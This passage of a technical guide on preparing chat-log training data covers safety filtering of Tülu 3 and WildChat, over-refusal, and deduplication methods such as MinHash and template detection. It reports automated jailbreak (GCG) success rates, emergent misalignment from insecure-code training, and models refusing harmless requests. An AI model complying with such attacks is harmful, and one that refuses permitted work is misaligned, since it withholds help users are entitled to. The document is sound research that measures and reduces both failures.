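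| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Swapping the labels slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics. The last result is the most useful for anyone who regenerates answers, because it suggests that a few answering models caused most of the damage. Checking how often a candidate model complies with unsafe prompts takes much less work than finding the bad answers later.

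The ranking also beat a language model that judged the toxicity of the answers, except when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for the judge. However, the test covered only one type of harmful request, and the ranking was built to find that type.

### Harmless-looking examples and SafeTulu

If harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safety, a text-based filter will miss them. Reddy and colleagues tried to find them in Tülu 3's 939,343 fine-tuning examples by comparing gradients.

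A gradient is a long list of numbers that gives, for each of a model's parameters, the direction and size of the change that one training example calls for. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also makes the model better at reproducing the other. For a small training step of size η on example a, the loss on example b changes by approximately

−η (g_a · g_b)

where g_a and g_b are the two gradients and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. If b is an unsafe answer and the product is large and positive, training on a makes that unsafe answer more likely, even if a is a maths problem.

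Full gradients for a million examples are too large to store, so the researchers used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, took gradients from only its last four blocks of layers, and compressed them to 64 numbers per layer. Processing all of Tülu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 chips, or roughly $20 at the price Goodfire assumed.

They compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, removed the 20% that matched most closely, and called the remaining data SafeTulu. For comparison, they made three other versions by removing 20% at random, the 20% that a language model judged least safe, or the 20% chosen by He and colleagues' older gradient method. They fine-tuned each model three times on each version. The table gives the average success rate of GCG, an automated attack, on a standard set of harmful requests.

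| Model | All of Tülu 3 | Random removal | Language-model judge | Older gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu did best for every model. The paper's headline figure of 22% is the relative reduction for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0% (10.7 percentage points). Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding rose or fell only slightly. On a second attack, which uses a longer conversation, SafeTulu reduced the success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, but the rate was still at least 36% for every model.

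The advantage over the judge is clear for Qwen and the small Llama model. It is less certain for Olmo, where the gap is five points and results varied considerably between runs. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the improvement from the judge was almost two-thirds as large as SafeTulu's.

#### What follows for content filters

The comparison is weaker evidence against content filters than it looks, because the judge seems to have run out of unsafe examples before reaching the 20% removed. It scored each example from 0 to 5, and when many examples shared the score at the cutoff, the software chose among them at random. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in three maths collections, two coding and reasoning collections, a set of table questions and a group of science tasks. Such different material is unlikely to be equally unsafe, so most of these removals were probably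 random draws among examples with the same low score. If so, only about 5% of Tülu 3 scored above the cutoff, and most of the 20% was chosen at random.

A test that varied how much data was removed supports this. With the small Llama model, attack success was lowest, at 35.0%, when the judge removed 10% of the data, and rose to 39.0% at 20% and 43.0% at 40%. The gradient method reached its best result, 30.3%, at 20% and also did worse at 40%. The gap between the two methods is about nine points at 20% removal, but about five when each uses its best setting.

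Tülu 3 was already fairly clean, so a content filter had far less to find in it than in a raw chat log like WildChat. Developers should therefore still moderate WildChat by content, and consider gradient filtering later, on the finished mix. They should stop removing examples when the classifier's scores no longer separate them, rather than remove a fixed quota.

SafeTulu doesn't suggest that WildChat is an especially bad influence either. The gradient method removed 18.7% of the WildChat examples in Tülu 3, slightly less than the overall 20%, while the judge removed 28.2%. One WildChat example the gradient method removed was a user writing "hi" and the assistant offering to help.

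The reason such examples would weaken safety is unclear. The removed data contained more failed attempts to run code and more simple arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". They could test the idea by removing only one kind of example and retraining.

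Filtering out flagged prompts may not change a model's behaviour. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested language-model judges, gradient methods and methods based on internal activity on a range of behaviours, and for most of those behaviours, none beat removing data at random. In one case, removing 10% of the data did not make a model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words. When the researchers mixed data known to cause emergent misalignment into harmless data, a language-model judge was best at finding it.

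These findings are compatible with SafeTulu. A judge can pick out visibly bad examples, but if a behaviour can arise from many parts of the data, removing some of those parts leaves enough to produce it. Reddy and colleagues' own work on emergent misalignment points to another limit. In a Mistral model already trained on insecure code, a gradient comparison ranked an insecure example above a secure one 86.5% of the time. Before that training, it did so 43.1% of the time, no better than chance, so the method could not warn a developer before training, when the warning is needed.

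### Too many refusals

The opposite mistake is over-refusal, in which a model is trained to refuse harmless requests. It often comes from safety data in which a superficial feature of the prompt predicts a refusal. Safety datasets contain many short, blunt requests, and if nearly all of them are paired with refusals, the model can learn to refuse short requests on sensitive subjects even when they are harmless.

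Suppose a mix has 10,000 one-sentence questions about drugs, weapons and hacking, and 9,500 of them are paired with refusals. A model that refuses all 10,000 matches the training data 95% of the time, so it gains little by learning to recognise the other 500. WildChat makes the imbalance easy to miss, because many of its harmless prompts are long. A developer can check for it by sorting the final mix by prompt length and subject and counting the refusals in each group. Adding harmless prompts of the same length and style, like the contrast cases in WildJailbreak, makes refusing everything match the training data less often.

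Preference data can cause over-refusal too. The bottom of Goodfire's ranking of OLMo 2 pairs contained cases in which the preferred answer was a refusal. One prompt asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, and the preferred answer was a refusal on the grounds that sarcasm would not be "appropriate or productive". Removing only the pairs that reward compliance would leave these in place and could make the model refuse more often.

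In the SafeTulu experiment, models trained on all of Tülu 3 refused between 50% and 71% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Training on SafeTulu instead changed these rates by less than four percentage points. Reducing compliance with harmful requests and reducing over-refusal are evidently separate tasks, so a developer has to measure both.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a language model replace the dangerous details in 2,500 harmful prompts with harmless ones, creating matched pairs that shared most of their wording. They produced versions in 44 languages. Training on the result made models more resistant to attack and reduced over-refusal. But when safety experts reviewed a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels and only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Replacing a few words doesn't always make a request harmless, so a developer should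 check such pairs before attaching full answers to them.

Tests of Olmo 3.1 32B are a reason to keep flagged prompts in languages other than English. The model complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English, but with 13.7% of the same requests in translation. Refusal data in other languages is scarce, and flagged prompts from WildChat could help supply it, since about half of that dataset is not in English.

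### Writing safe answers

A safe answer doesn't have to be a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues separate harmless prompts that deserve a full answer from those where a useful answer should leave out certain details. For example, an answer can explain how a poison affects the body without explaining how to obtain or use it. Someone who mentions suicide needs a supportive reply, and a one-line refusal could do harm.

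NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) describes a way to produce such answers. The developers place each unsafe prompt inside instructions that tell the answering model how to respond safely, and they vary these instructions by the kind of request. A safety classifier then checks the answers, and the developers discard those that fail. If a developer then trains a model on the original prompts paired with the remaining answers, the model learns to respond safely without the added instructions.

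This process needs a classifier that can judge answers, not just prompts. It should also take the prompt as input, because "yes, that amount is enough" could be about flour or an overdose. However, a classifier that penalises an answer for the prompt's content will reject good refusals. The judge in the SafeTulu experiment was given both the prompt and the answer, and it removed 44% of the examples from WildGuardMix and 33% from WildJailbreak, although many of these examples were there to teach refusals.

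A safety check also doesn't detect overly cautious answers, since a refusal of a harmless question passes easily. A developer can run a second check for refusals, like the one WildGuard provides, and rewrite those given to harmless prompts.

### The case for keeping toxic text

Some researchers argue that removing all toxic text makes a model harder to control. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained small language models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. Models trained on more of this text represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal activity. They wrote more toxic text by default, but it was easier to suppress by adjusting that activity as they wrote. After the adjustment, models trained on some toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than those trained on none.

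This is a good argument against filtering pretraining text too strictly, but it has little bearing on prompts. The models in the experiment learned to predict the toxic text itself, whereas fine-tuning usually trains only on the answers. By the time a developer adds WildChat, the model has normally been trained on a great deal of abusive web text, and a few thousand obscene prompts would add very little. The benefit also depended on a correction afterwards, and without one, keeping harmful answers in the fine-tuning data makes the model less safe.

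## Finding duplicate prompts

A moderated chat log still contains many repeated prompts. Some are identical, and others differ only by a typo or a name. A script may send the same instructions thousands of times, each time followed by a new document, and two strangers may ask the same question in completely different words. No single method finds all of these, so it makes sense to start with the one that needs the least compute and use the more compute-intensive ones on whatever is left.

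A developer who will train only on first prompts should compare only those. Comparing all of the user's messages together is better for training on whole conversations, because two conversations that open with "hi" may have nothing else in common.

### Exact matching

Exact matching finds prompts that are the same apart from capital letters and spacing. A program converts each prompt to lower case, replaces every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space, and calculates a hash, a short code derived from the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and with a good function such as SHA-256, different texts practically never do. The program records each new hash and marks a prompt as a duplicate if its hash is already recorded.

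Each prompt needs only one lookup, so doubling the size of the collection doubles the time. The hashes for all 3.2 million conversations in the open version of WildChat-4.8M would take about 100 megabytes, which any laptop can handle.

Exact matching on simplified text catches repeated greetings, prompts that people copied from a website, requests that a user sent again after a poor answer, and conversations that appear in two overlapping collections. It misses prompts that differ by even a full stop. Removing punctuation would fix this, but otherwise identical questions about C, C++ and C# would then match. Collapsing spaces can also merge different prompts, though rarely, because the spaces at the start of a line can decide whether Python code works. The developer should use the simplified text only for the comparison and train on the original.

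A prompt that many people send can still be useful for training. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, dropped every WildChat conversation whose first message appeared word for word at least 50 times. They were training a model to imitate users in long conversations about a task, so losing the conversations that opened with "hi" did little harm. A general assistant has to answer greetings, so its developer should keep at least one copy of each.

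### MinHash

MinHash finds near-duplicates, which are prompts that share most of their wording without being identical. It relies on a measure called Jaccard similarity. A program splits each prompt into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words, often five. If A and B are the sets of sequences from two prompts, their similarity is the number of sequences in both divided by the number in either:

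J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Please write a poem about autumn leaves" has seven words and therefore three five-word sequences. Changing "leaves" to "rain" alters only the last of them. The two prompts share two of four distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.5.

Calculating this for every pair would take far too long, because 3.2 million prompts form about 5 trillion pairs. MinHash avoids most of these calculations in two steps.

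#### Signatures

The program first reduces each prompt to a list of numbers, called a signature. To get each number, it applies a hash function that gives every word sequence in the prompt an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest. When two prompts are compared, each distinct sequence in them is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. If that sequence occurs in both prompts, their smallest numbers match, and otherwise they differ. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity.

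One number gives a very rough estimate, so the program repeats this with many hash functions. With 250 hash functions, the share of matching numbers for a pair with similarity J has a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/250), which is about 0.03 when J is 0.7.

#### Banding

The program then divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares two prompts only if their signatures are identical in at least one band. It can find these matches by hashing each band, just as exact matching hashes a whole prompt.

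For a pair with similarity s, all r numbers in a band match with probability s^r. The chance that none of the b bands match is (1 − s^r)^b, so the pair comes up for comparison with probability

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The table shows two ways of dividing 250 numbers.

| Similarity of the pair | Found with 25 bands of 10 | Found with 50 bands of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 80% |
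| 0.6 | 14% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With 25 bands of 10 and a nominal threshold of 0.7, the search misses almost half the pairs whose similarity is exactly 0.7. Using 50 bands of 5 finds nearly all of them, but also returns most pairs at 0.5. The program can then calculate the actual similarity of each pair it finds and discard those below 0.7, though this takes more time.

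Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, deduplicated first prompts from WildChat's first release using five-word sequences, a threshold of 0.7 and 250 hash functions. They considered this important because a few users had sent many similar prompts. They ended up with 110,163 prompts from about a million conversations, but deduplication explains only part of the drop because they also kept only prompts of 128 to 1,024 characters.

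#### Short prompts

MinHash works badly on short prompts because one changed word affects up to five sequences. In a prompt of n words, changing a word near the middle leaves n − 9 shared sequences out of n + 1 different ones, so the similarity is

J = (n − 9) / (n + 1)

Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word prompt gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 between the original's five-word sequences and the edited version's. For a 20-word prompt, the similarity is 0.52. A prompt needs at least 33 words for the similarity to stay above 0.7. In a nine-word prompt, all five sequences contain the middle word, so changing it reduces the similarity to zero.

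The minimum length that Li and colleagues set helps less than one might expect. An English prompt of 128 characters has about 22 words, so changing one word lowers its similarity to the original to 0.57. With 25 bands of 10, a search would find such a pair only 8% of the time.

Prompts with fewer than five words contain no five-word sequences. Some programs skip them, but a poorly written one might give them all the same empty signature and treat "thanks" and "tell me a joke" as duplicates. Shorter sequences help but produce more false matches. The simplest solution is to use only exact matching for prompts of fewer than about ten words.

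Chinese causes a related problem because it is written without spaces. A program that splits text at spaces may treat a whole Chinese sentence as one word. For Chinese prompts, the developer should use sequences of characters instead of words.

#### Groups of near-duplicates

Programs often link matching pairs into groups, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group. This makes MinHash better at finding large groups than you would expect from the table. In a group of 5,000 prompts that all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, each prompt would match about 120 others despite the 2.4% rate, and the links would probably join nearly the whole group.

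Linking can also group prompts that have little in common when they are at opposite ends of a long chain. Comparing every member of a group with one chosen prompt prevents this.

### Template families

A template family is a set of prompts built from one fixed text with a part that changes, and it usually comes from a script. MinHash finds the family if the changing part is short. Suppose a template has F fixed words followed by V words that differ completely from one prompt to the next. With five-word sequences, the similarity of two such prompts is

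J = (F − 4) / (F + 2V − 4)

Two prompts that share 100 words of instructions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.71 if each ends with a different 20-word product name and description. If each ends with a different 300-word job advertisement instead, the similarity falls to 0.14, and MinHash will almost certainly miss the pair.

Templates of this kind account for 39% of the open version of WildChat-4.8M, according to Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who compared the dataset with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, and the ten largest account for 16.7%.

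| What the template asks for | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Play a character called Zexy in a group chat on the gaming platform Blockman Go | 200,698 | 6.27% |
| Write a prompt for the image generator Midjourney | 145,547 | 4.55% |
| Generate training data with different styles of thinking marked by tags | 44,020 | 1.38% |
| Write about a film or series in Russian | 33,691 | 1.05% |
| Decide whether a text is a job description | 24,949 | 0.78% |
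| Write three questions and answers about a passage in Vietnamese | 21,045 | 0.66% |
| Label names and concepts in a financial text | 18,348 | 0.57% |
| Put ingredients into a standard format | 17,099 | 0.53% |
| Translate recipes from English into French | 15,589 | 0.49% |
| Summarise a job advertisement | 14,185 | 0.44% |

Most of these look like parts of commercial products or data-processing jobs. All except the Midjourney template occur in sharp bursts after September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything after that date from their main analysis, which suited a study of ordinary users. Doing the same with training data would needlessly discard the genuine conversations from that period.

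The 39% is probably too low. The definition excludes a template with less than 500 characters of fixed text, or one that a script used only 80 times. When Hicke and Tomlinson removed the templated conversations, the bursts shrank by more than half, but the numbers of users and conversations remained abnormally high. They concluded that their rule probably misses other automated use.

#### Counting common word sequences

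Counting repeated word sequences can also reveal templates. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) counted every seven-word sequence in the first prompt of each conversation in WildChat's first release and read the most frequent ones. Several belonged to templates, one of which appeared in 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates reduced the English part by 20%, from 478,498 conversations to 384,336. That template could account for up to 86% of the reduction. It was probably the Midjourney template, the only one of the ten above that was already common before September 2024.

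This method finds the fixed text wherever it is in the prompt. But people also use the same phrases by chance. Hundreds of users might type the seven-word sequence "write a short story about a girl", so someone has to read the list and decide which sequences come from templates.

As a check, Naous and colleagues compared first prompts in their training and test sets and found that only 4.19% of seven-word sequences overlapped. This is limited evidence of thorough cleaning because they had put all of a user's conversations into the same set. A template that only one person used could not appear in both sets, however many copies remained in the training data.

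#### Comparing how prompts begin

Gul and colleagues used a rule instead of reading the conversations. They dropped an English conversation if at least 50 conversations began with its first seven words and at least 15 began with its first twelve. The second condition keeps ordinary requests from being dropped. Fifty people might start with "can you write me a short story", but 15 of them are unlikely to continue with the same five words.

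Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took a third approach in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study of how to explain model behaviour. They grouped prompts by their first 100 characters, ignoring differences in spacing, and kept at most five from each group. This catches much smaller families than a rule that requires 100 conversations, and it limits the damage when different requests are grouped by mistake. If six people paste the same opening and then ask different things, only one of their prompts is lost.

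All rules based on openings miss a template whose changing part comes early. For example, a script might send "Write a product description for a blue ceramic mug in under 100 words, with a friendly tone and three bullet points", then send the same prompt with "folding garden chair" in place of "blue ceramic mug". The openings match for only six words, or 34 characters including the space after them, which is too short for any of these three rules. Counting seven-word sequences would find the template easily, because "in under 100 words, with a friendly" appears in every prompt.

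Prompts that share an opening can still be useful. The Zexy template sets rules for the character, but the group chat after it may contain messages from real people. Deleting the template and keeping the messages might save some useful prompts, but it would take extra work, and many of the messages would make little sense without the rules. A developer should read a few dozen prompts from each very large family before deciding what to remove.

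#### Looking at one account at a time

Scripts are sometimes easier to find by looking at what each account sent. WildChat has no account names, but it gives each user's IP address as an anonymous code. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used these codes to find real users for its study of how well chatbots adapt to individuals.

They divided each message into 120-character windows, starting a new one every 60 characters, and hashed each window. They classified a user as a script if the same window appeared in at least eight messages, or in at least five if those were more than 40% of the user's messages. This removed 5,777 accounts and left 92,557. They then used a language model to classify whether each remaining user treated the chatbot as an assistant or as a programming tool, which can reveal scripts that don't repeat much text.

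The rule can detect a template after only eight messages, long before the template becomes common in the whole collection. It also works when the changing part comes first, though more slowly. A longer product name shifts the fixed text, so the windows in two messages may start at different points in it. There are 60 possible starting points, so once a script has sent 421 messages, at least eight must have windows that start at the same point. This holds if the fixed text has at least 179 characters, enough to contain a full window from any of those starting points.

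The main risk is removing prompts written by real people. A student who pastes the same essay eight times and asks for a different change each time would look like a script. So might an office where several people share an address and use a standard request.

Per-account detection will probably also work less well on WildChat-4.8M than on the first release. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. These made up 0.2% of all addresses but 21% of the conversations. The remaining 2.5 million conversations came from 1.8 million addresses, an average of 1.4 each, and the bursts of templated prompts came with bursts of new addresses. Someone seems to have spread the scripts over many addresses, which a rule that requires eight messages from one address can't detect.

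The table compares the five approaches.

| Source | What counts as a repeat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Same first 500 characters in at least 100 conversations | Misses short or less common templates |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Same first 100 characters; keeps up to five | Misses templates that change near the start |
| Gul and colleagues | Same first 7 words at least 50 times and same first 12 words at least 15 times | Misses templates that change near the start |
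| Naous and colleagues | Very common seven-word sequences anywhere | Someone has to read the list |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same 120 characters in several messages from one account | Misses scripts spread over many addresses |

For WildChat-4.8M, the best combination is probably the 100-character rule with a cap, followed by a count of common word sequences in the remaining prompts. The rule takes a few lines of code and deals with most of the large families. The count finds templates whose text varies near the start, and it leaves a much shorter list to read because the biggest families no longer fill it.

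### Embeddings

The methods described so far compare wording, so they can't match two people who ask the same thing in different words. Embeddings can. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a good embedding model produces similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

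cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot stands for the same product used to compare gradients, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, and close to 0 if they are largely unrelated.

Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates from ExpGuard's training data when their cosine similarity was above 0.9, using embeddings from the Sentence-BERT family of models. Repeats were likely because GPT-4o had written several prompts about each technical term from a limited set of instruction templates.

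#### Avoiding trillions of comparisons

Comparing all 5 trillion pairs of embeddings in WildChat-4.8M would be slow even on good hardware. SemDeDup, a method Meta researchers published in 2023, sorts the embeddings into clusters and then compares only pairs in the same cluster.

Splitting 3.2 million prompts into 1,000 clusters of equal size leaves about 5 billion pairs to compare, a thousandth of the original number. Assigning the prompts to clusters takes another 3.2 billion comparisons on each pass through the collection, and it usually takes several passes. The method misses duplicates that are in different clusters, but very similar prompts are rarely separated this way.

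Real clusters vary widely in size. The Zexy prompts would probably all be in one cluster, and 200,698 prompts form 20 billion pairs, four times the total in the calculation above. Removing templates first therefore greatly reduces the computation.

#### Greedy selection

After computing the similarities between prompts, the program must choose which ones to keep. Greedy selection goes through the prompts in order and keeps each one unless it is too similar to one already kept.

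The result depends on the order in which the prompts are processed. Suppose the similarity is 0.92 between A and B, 0.92 between B and C, and 0.85 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.9, starting from A keeps A and C but drops B, while starting from B keeps only B. The difference hardly matters for one group, but a developer who sorts the collection by date or length will systematically favour some prompts. The developer can avoid this by shuffling the collection, or can sort it by something useful, such as quality.

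Another kind of greedy selection repeatedly adds the item least similar to those already chosen. Zhang and colleagues used it to pick 5,000 varied users from WildChat. The average distance between users, based on facts a language model inferred about them, rose from 0.656 in the unfiltered data to 0.737. Part of the increase may come from removing scripts and inactive users beforehand. When applied to prompts, this method can pick random typing and broken text, which are among the least similar items in a chat log.

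#### Requests that differ in one word

Similar meaning is not the same as needing the same answer. Consider two invented prompts:

- How do I enable automatic updates on my office laptop?
- How do I disable automatic updates on my office laptop?

The two prompts share two of their ten different five-word sequences, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.2 and MinHash keeps both. But their embeddings may well have a cosine similarity above 0.9, since the subject and nearly all the words are the same. Embedding-based deduplication would then remove one, although their correct answers are opposites.

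A third prompt, "What's the best way to stop my work computer from updating itself?", makes the same request as the second but shares no five-word sequence with it. An embedding model could easily give this pair a lower similarity score than the pair above. If it does, any threshold that merges this pair will also wrongly merge the pair above.

The problem is most serious in safety data such as Neuwinger and colleagues' matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Embedding deduplication could delete one prompt from many of these pairs, removing the contrast the model is meant to learn from. Developers should exclude such data from this step.

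For ordinary prompts, a language model can check the doubtful pairs by judging whether one answer would work for both. This is affordable if the developer sends the model only pairs near the threshold.

#### Long prompts and other languages

Many embedding models process only the beginning of a long text. The small model that Zhang and colleagues used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default processes only the first 256 tokens, far fewer than the average user message contains in the later WildChat data. If two prompts begin with the same 300-token instructions but continue with different documents, their embeddings are identical, and the program treats them as exact copies. A developer can use a model that accepts longer texts, or apply embeddings only to prompts that fit.

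An embedding model trained mostly on English may give unreliable similarity scores for Russian or Arabic prompts. A multilingual model places translations close together, so deduplication could remove the Russian version of a question because an English one exists, leaving less data for training the assistant to work in Russian. Deduplicating each language separately prevents this.

Given these risks, embeddings are best used with a high similarity threshold to remove the most obvious paraphrases. They can also show which subjects are overrepresented in a collection, but reducing their share is a decision about the training mix and doesn't require treating the prompts as duplicates.

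### Which copy to keep

If the duplicates are exact and the developer will write new answers, any copy will do. In other cases, the choice depends on what the developer needs:

- For training on recorded answers, keep the copy with the best answer, which will often be the one from the newest model.
- For training on whole conversations, keep one with several good turns, since many copies stop after the first.
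- If the copies come from different collections, keep the one with the clearest licence and consent.

Moderation results should be compared within each group of near-duplicates before the extra copies are deleted. Near-duplicates can fall on different sides of a classifier's threshold, so a group may contain both flagged and unflagged prompts. Automatically keeping an unflagged copy would let the request through because one variant scored slightly lower. It is safer to treat a mixed group as doubtful and have a stronger model or a person judge one example.

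For groups found with embeddings, you can also choose which prompt to keep by its position in the group. When Zhang and colleagues merged overlapping facts about a user, they kept the one closest to the centre of the group, giving more weight to facts that the language model was confident about. SemDeDup instead keeps the item furthest from the centre. The central prompt probably has the most typical wording, while a distant one adds more variety. If the similarity threshold is high, the prompts in a group are so similar that the choice makes little difference.

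When a developer keeps several prompts from the same template family, a random sample is better than the first few, because the earliest prompts from a script are often tests and may all contain similar material. It also helps to record how many copies each surviving prompt had, since recovering that number later would require repeating the deduplication.

### Checking a threshold

A threshold that works for one embedding model or type of text may be wrong for another. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on short statements about users, such as "a developer familiar with Flutter", and read the results. They chose 0.7, which left almost no duplicates and only occasionally merged two different facts. Full prompts about the same subject could easily merge at 0.7 even if they asked for different things, so Choi and colleagues' 0.9 is a more sensible starting point for them.

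The best way to check a threshold is to read pairs on both sides of it. For a threshold of 0.9, a developer could read 50 pairs with similarities between 0.85 and 0.9, and another 50 between 0.9 and 0.95. A pair counts as duplicates if one answer would serve both prompts. The threshold is too high if most pairs below it are duplicates, and too low if many pairs above it are not. Fifty pairs give only a rough estimate. If five of them are misclassified, the estimated error rate is 10% with a margin of about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to choose between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 but not between 0.89 and 0.9.

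MinHash needs an extra step because 25 bands of 10 hashes rarely find pairs with a similarity just below 0.7. The developer can find these pairs by running MinHash on a sample with 50 bands of 5, then calculate their actual similarity and sort them. Template rules are easier to check. Reading one or two prompts from each of the 774 templates in WildChat-4.8M would take an afternoon and cover 39% of the collection. Template families that just missed the cutoff, with perhaps 50 to 99 conversations, are also worth reading.

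The sample should contain only one pair from each group of duplicates. If the developer sampled randomly from all matching pairs, they would spend most of their time reading the same few prompts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. The Zexy template has about twice as many pairs as the Midjourney template and more than 60 times as many as the job description template. It also helps to sample short and long prompts separately and to include each major language, because a threshold that suits long English prompts may merge short Russian ones that ask for different things.

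## Deciding how far to deduplicate and how to mix sources

After finding the duplicates in a collection, a developer still has to decide how many copies of each prompt to keep and how much of the final mix should come from each source. Both decisions determine how strongly a given kind of prompt influences the model.

### How repeated prompts affect training

Each copy of a prompt counts as a separate training example, so one script can influence the model as much as thousands of people who each sent one prompt. If a developer draws 300,000 conversations at random from the open version of WildChat-4.8M, about 18,800 will come from the scripted Zexy role-play template and 13,600 from the Midjourney template.

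Answer length changes these weights if the loss is summed over all tokens, because longer answers then count for more. Averaging the loss within each example gives all examples equal weight. Lambert and colleagues summed the loss for Tülu 3 because summing generally worked better in early tests. When the loss is summed, 1,000 templated prompts with 800-token answers weigh as much as 8,000 prompts with 100-token answers. A developer should therefore measure each template family's share of answer tokens as well as prompts.

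Repetition also encourages memorisation. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web text dataset. Their models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

Those models were trained to predict every word of their training text. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains only on the answers, so little in the training pushes the model to memorise the prompts. But if 5,000 copies of a question all have the same recorded answer, the model may learn to reproduce that answer, along with any mistake or name it contains. Writing a new answer for each copy reduces that risk, but the question is still overrepresented in the training data.

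Repeating a small part of the data many times can make a model worse overall. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, repeated 0.1% of a pretraining set 100 times, so that it filled about a tenth of the training run. A model with 800 million parameters trained this way performed only as well as one half its size. The size of this effect may not carry over to WildChat, because the copies in a template family differ in part and fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining. But templates make up 39% of the collection, so the risk is worth taking seriously.

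### Experiments in which repetition helped

Repeating the whole training set is different because it leaves the relative weights of the examples unchanged. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared many passes over a few examples with one pass over many. They used Olmo 3's reasoning data, in which each answer includes a long chain of thought. Every run in the table made 51,200 training updates, each on one example. The scores are average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test.

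| Passes × examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Scores stopped improving at about the point when a model could predict almost every token of its training answers. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using this as a signal to stop training, which would have prevented the smallest model's steep decline. The models' loss on unseen examples, the usual measure of overfitting, rose as their test scores improved. The researchers call this result an open problem.

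Repeating examples helped partly because it taught the models to finish their answers, and an unfinished answer can't be marked correct. Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. This benefit should be smaller for ordinary chat answers, which are much shorter.

For a general mix, however, Lambert and colleagues found that two passes worked best when they fine-tuned a Llama model on the older Tülu 2 data. With the Tülu 3 data, average scores kept rising as they increased the training set from small samples to the full mix. A developer with few long reasoning examples should try many passes, but for chat data it makes more sense to start with two and use as many different prompts as the budget allows.

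In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers each time it sees a prompt, so repeating the prompt doesn't repeat the text it learns from. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. The model evidently already had most of the ability. But many chat prompts have no answer that a program can check. A scripted labelling task may also soon become so easy that every answer gets the same score and the model learns nothing from it.

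Extra passes can also make little difference. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly pretrained model on 500 million more tokens each, using a different source of text for each copy, then gave them all the same post-training. The preference training, meant to make the models more helpful, also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. A model trained on safety text, such as critiques of harmful answers, lost less of its tendency to refuse than one trained on ordinary web text.

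The safety corpus had only 219 million tokens, so training went through it about 2.3 times. To test whether the repetition mattered, the researchers trained another version on a single pass. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell during preference training.

| Test | Web text | Safety text, 2.3 passes | Safety text, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
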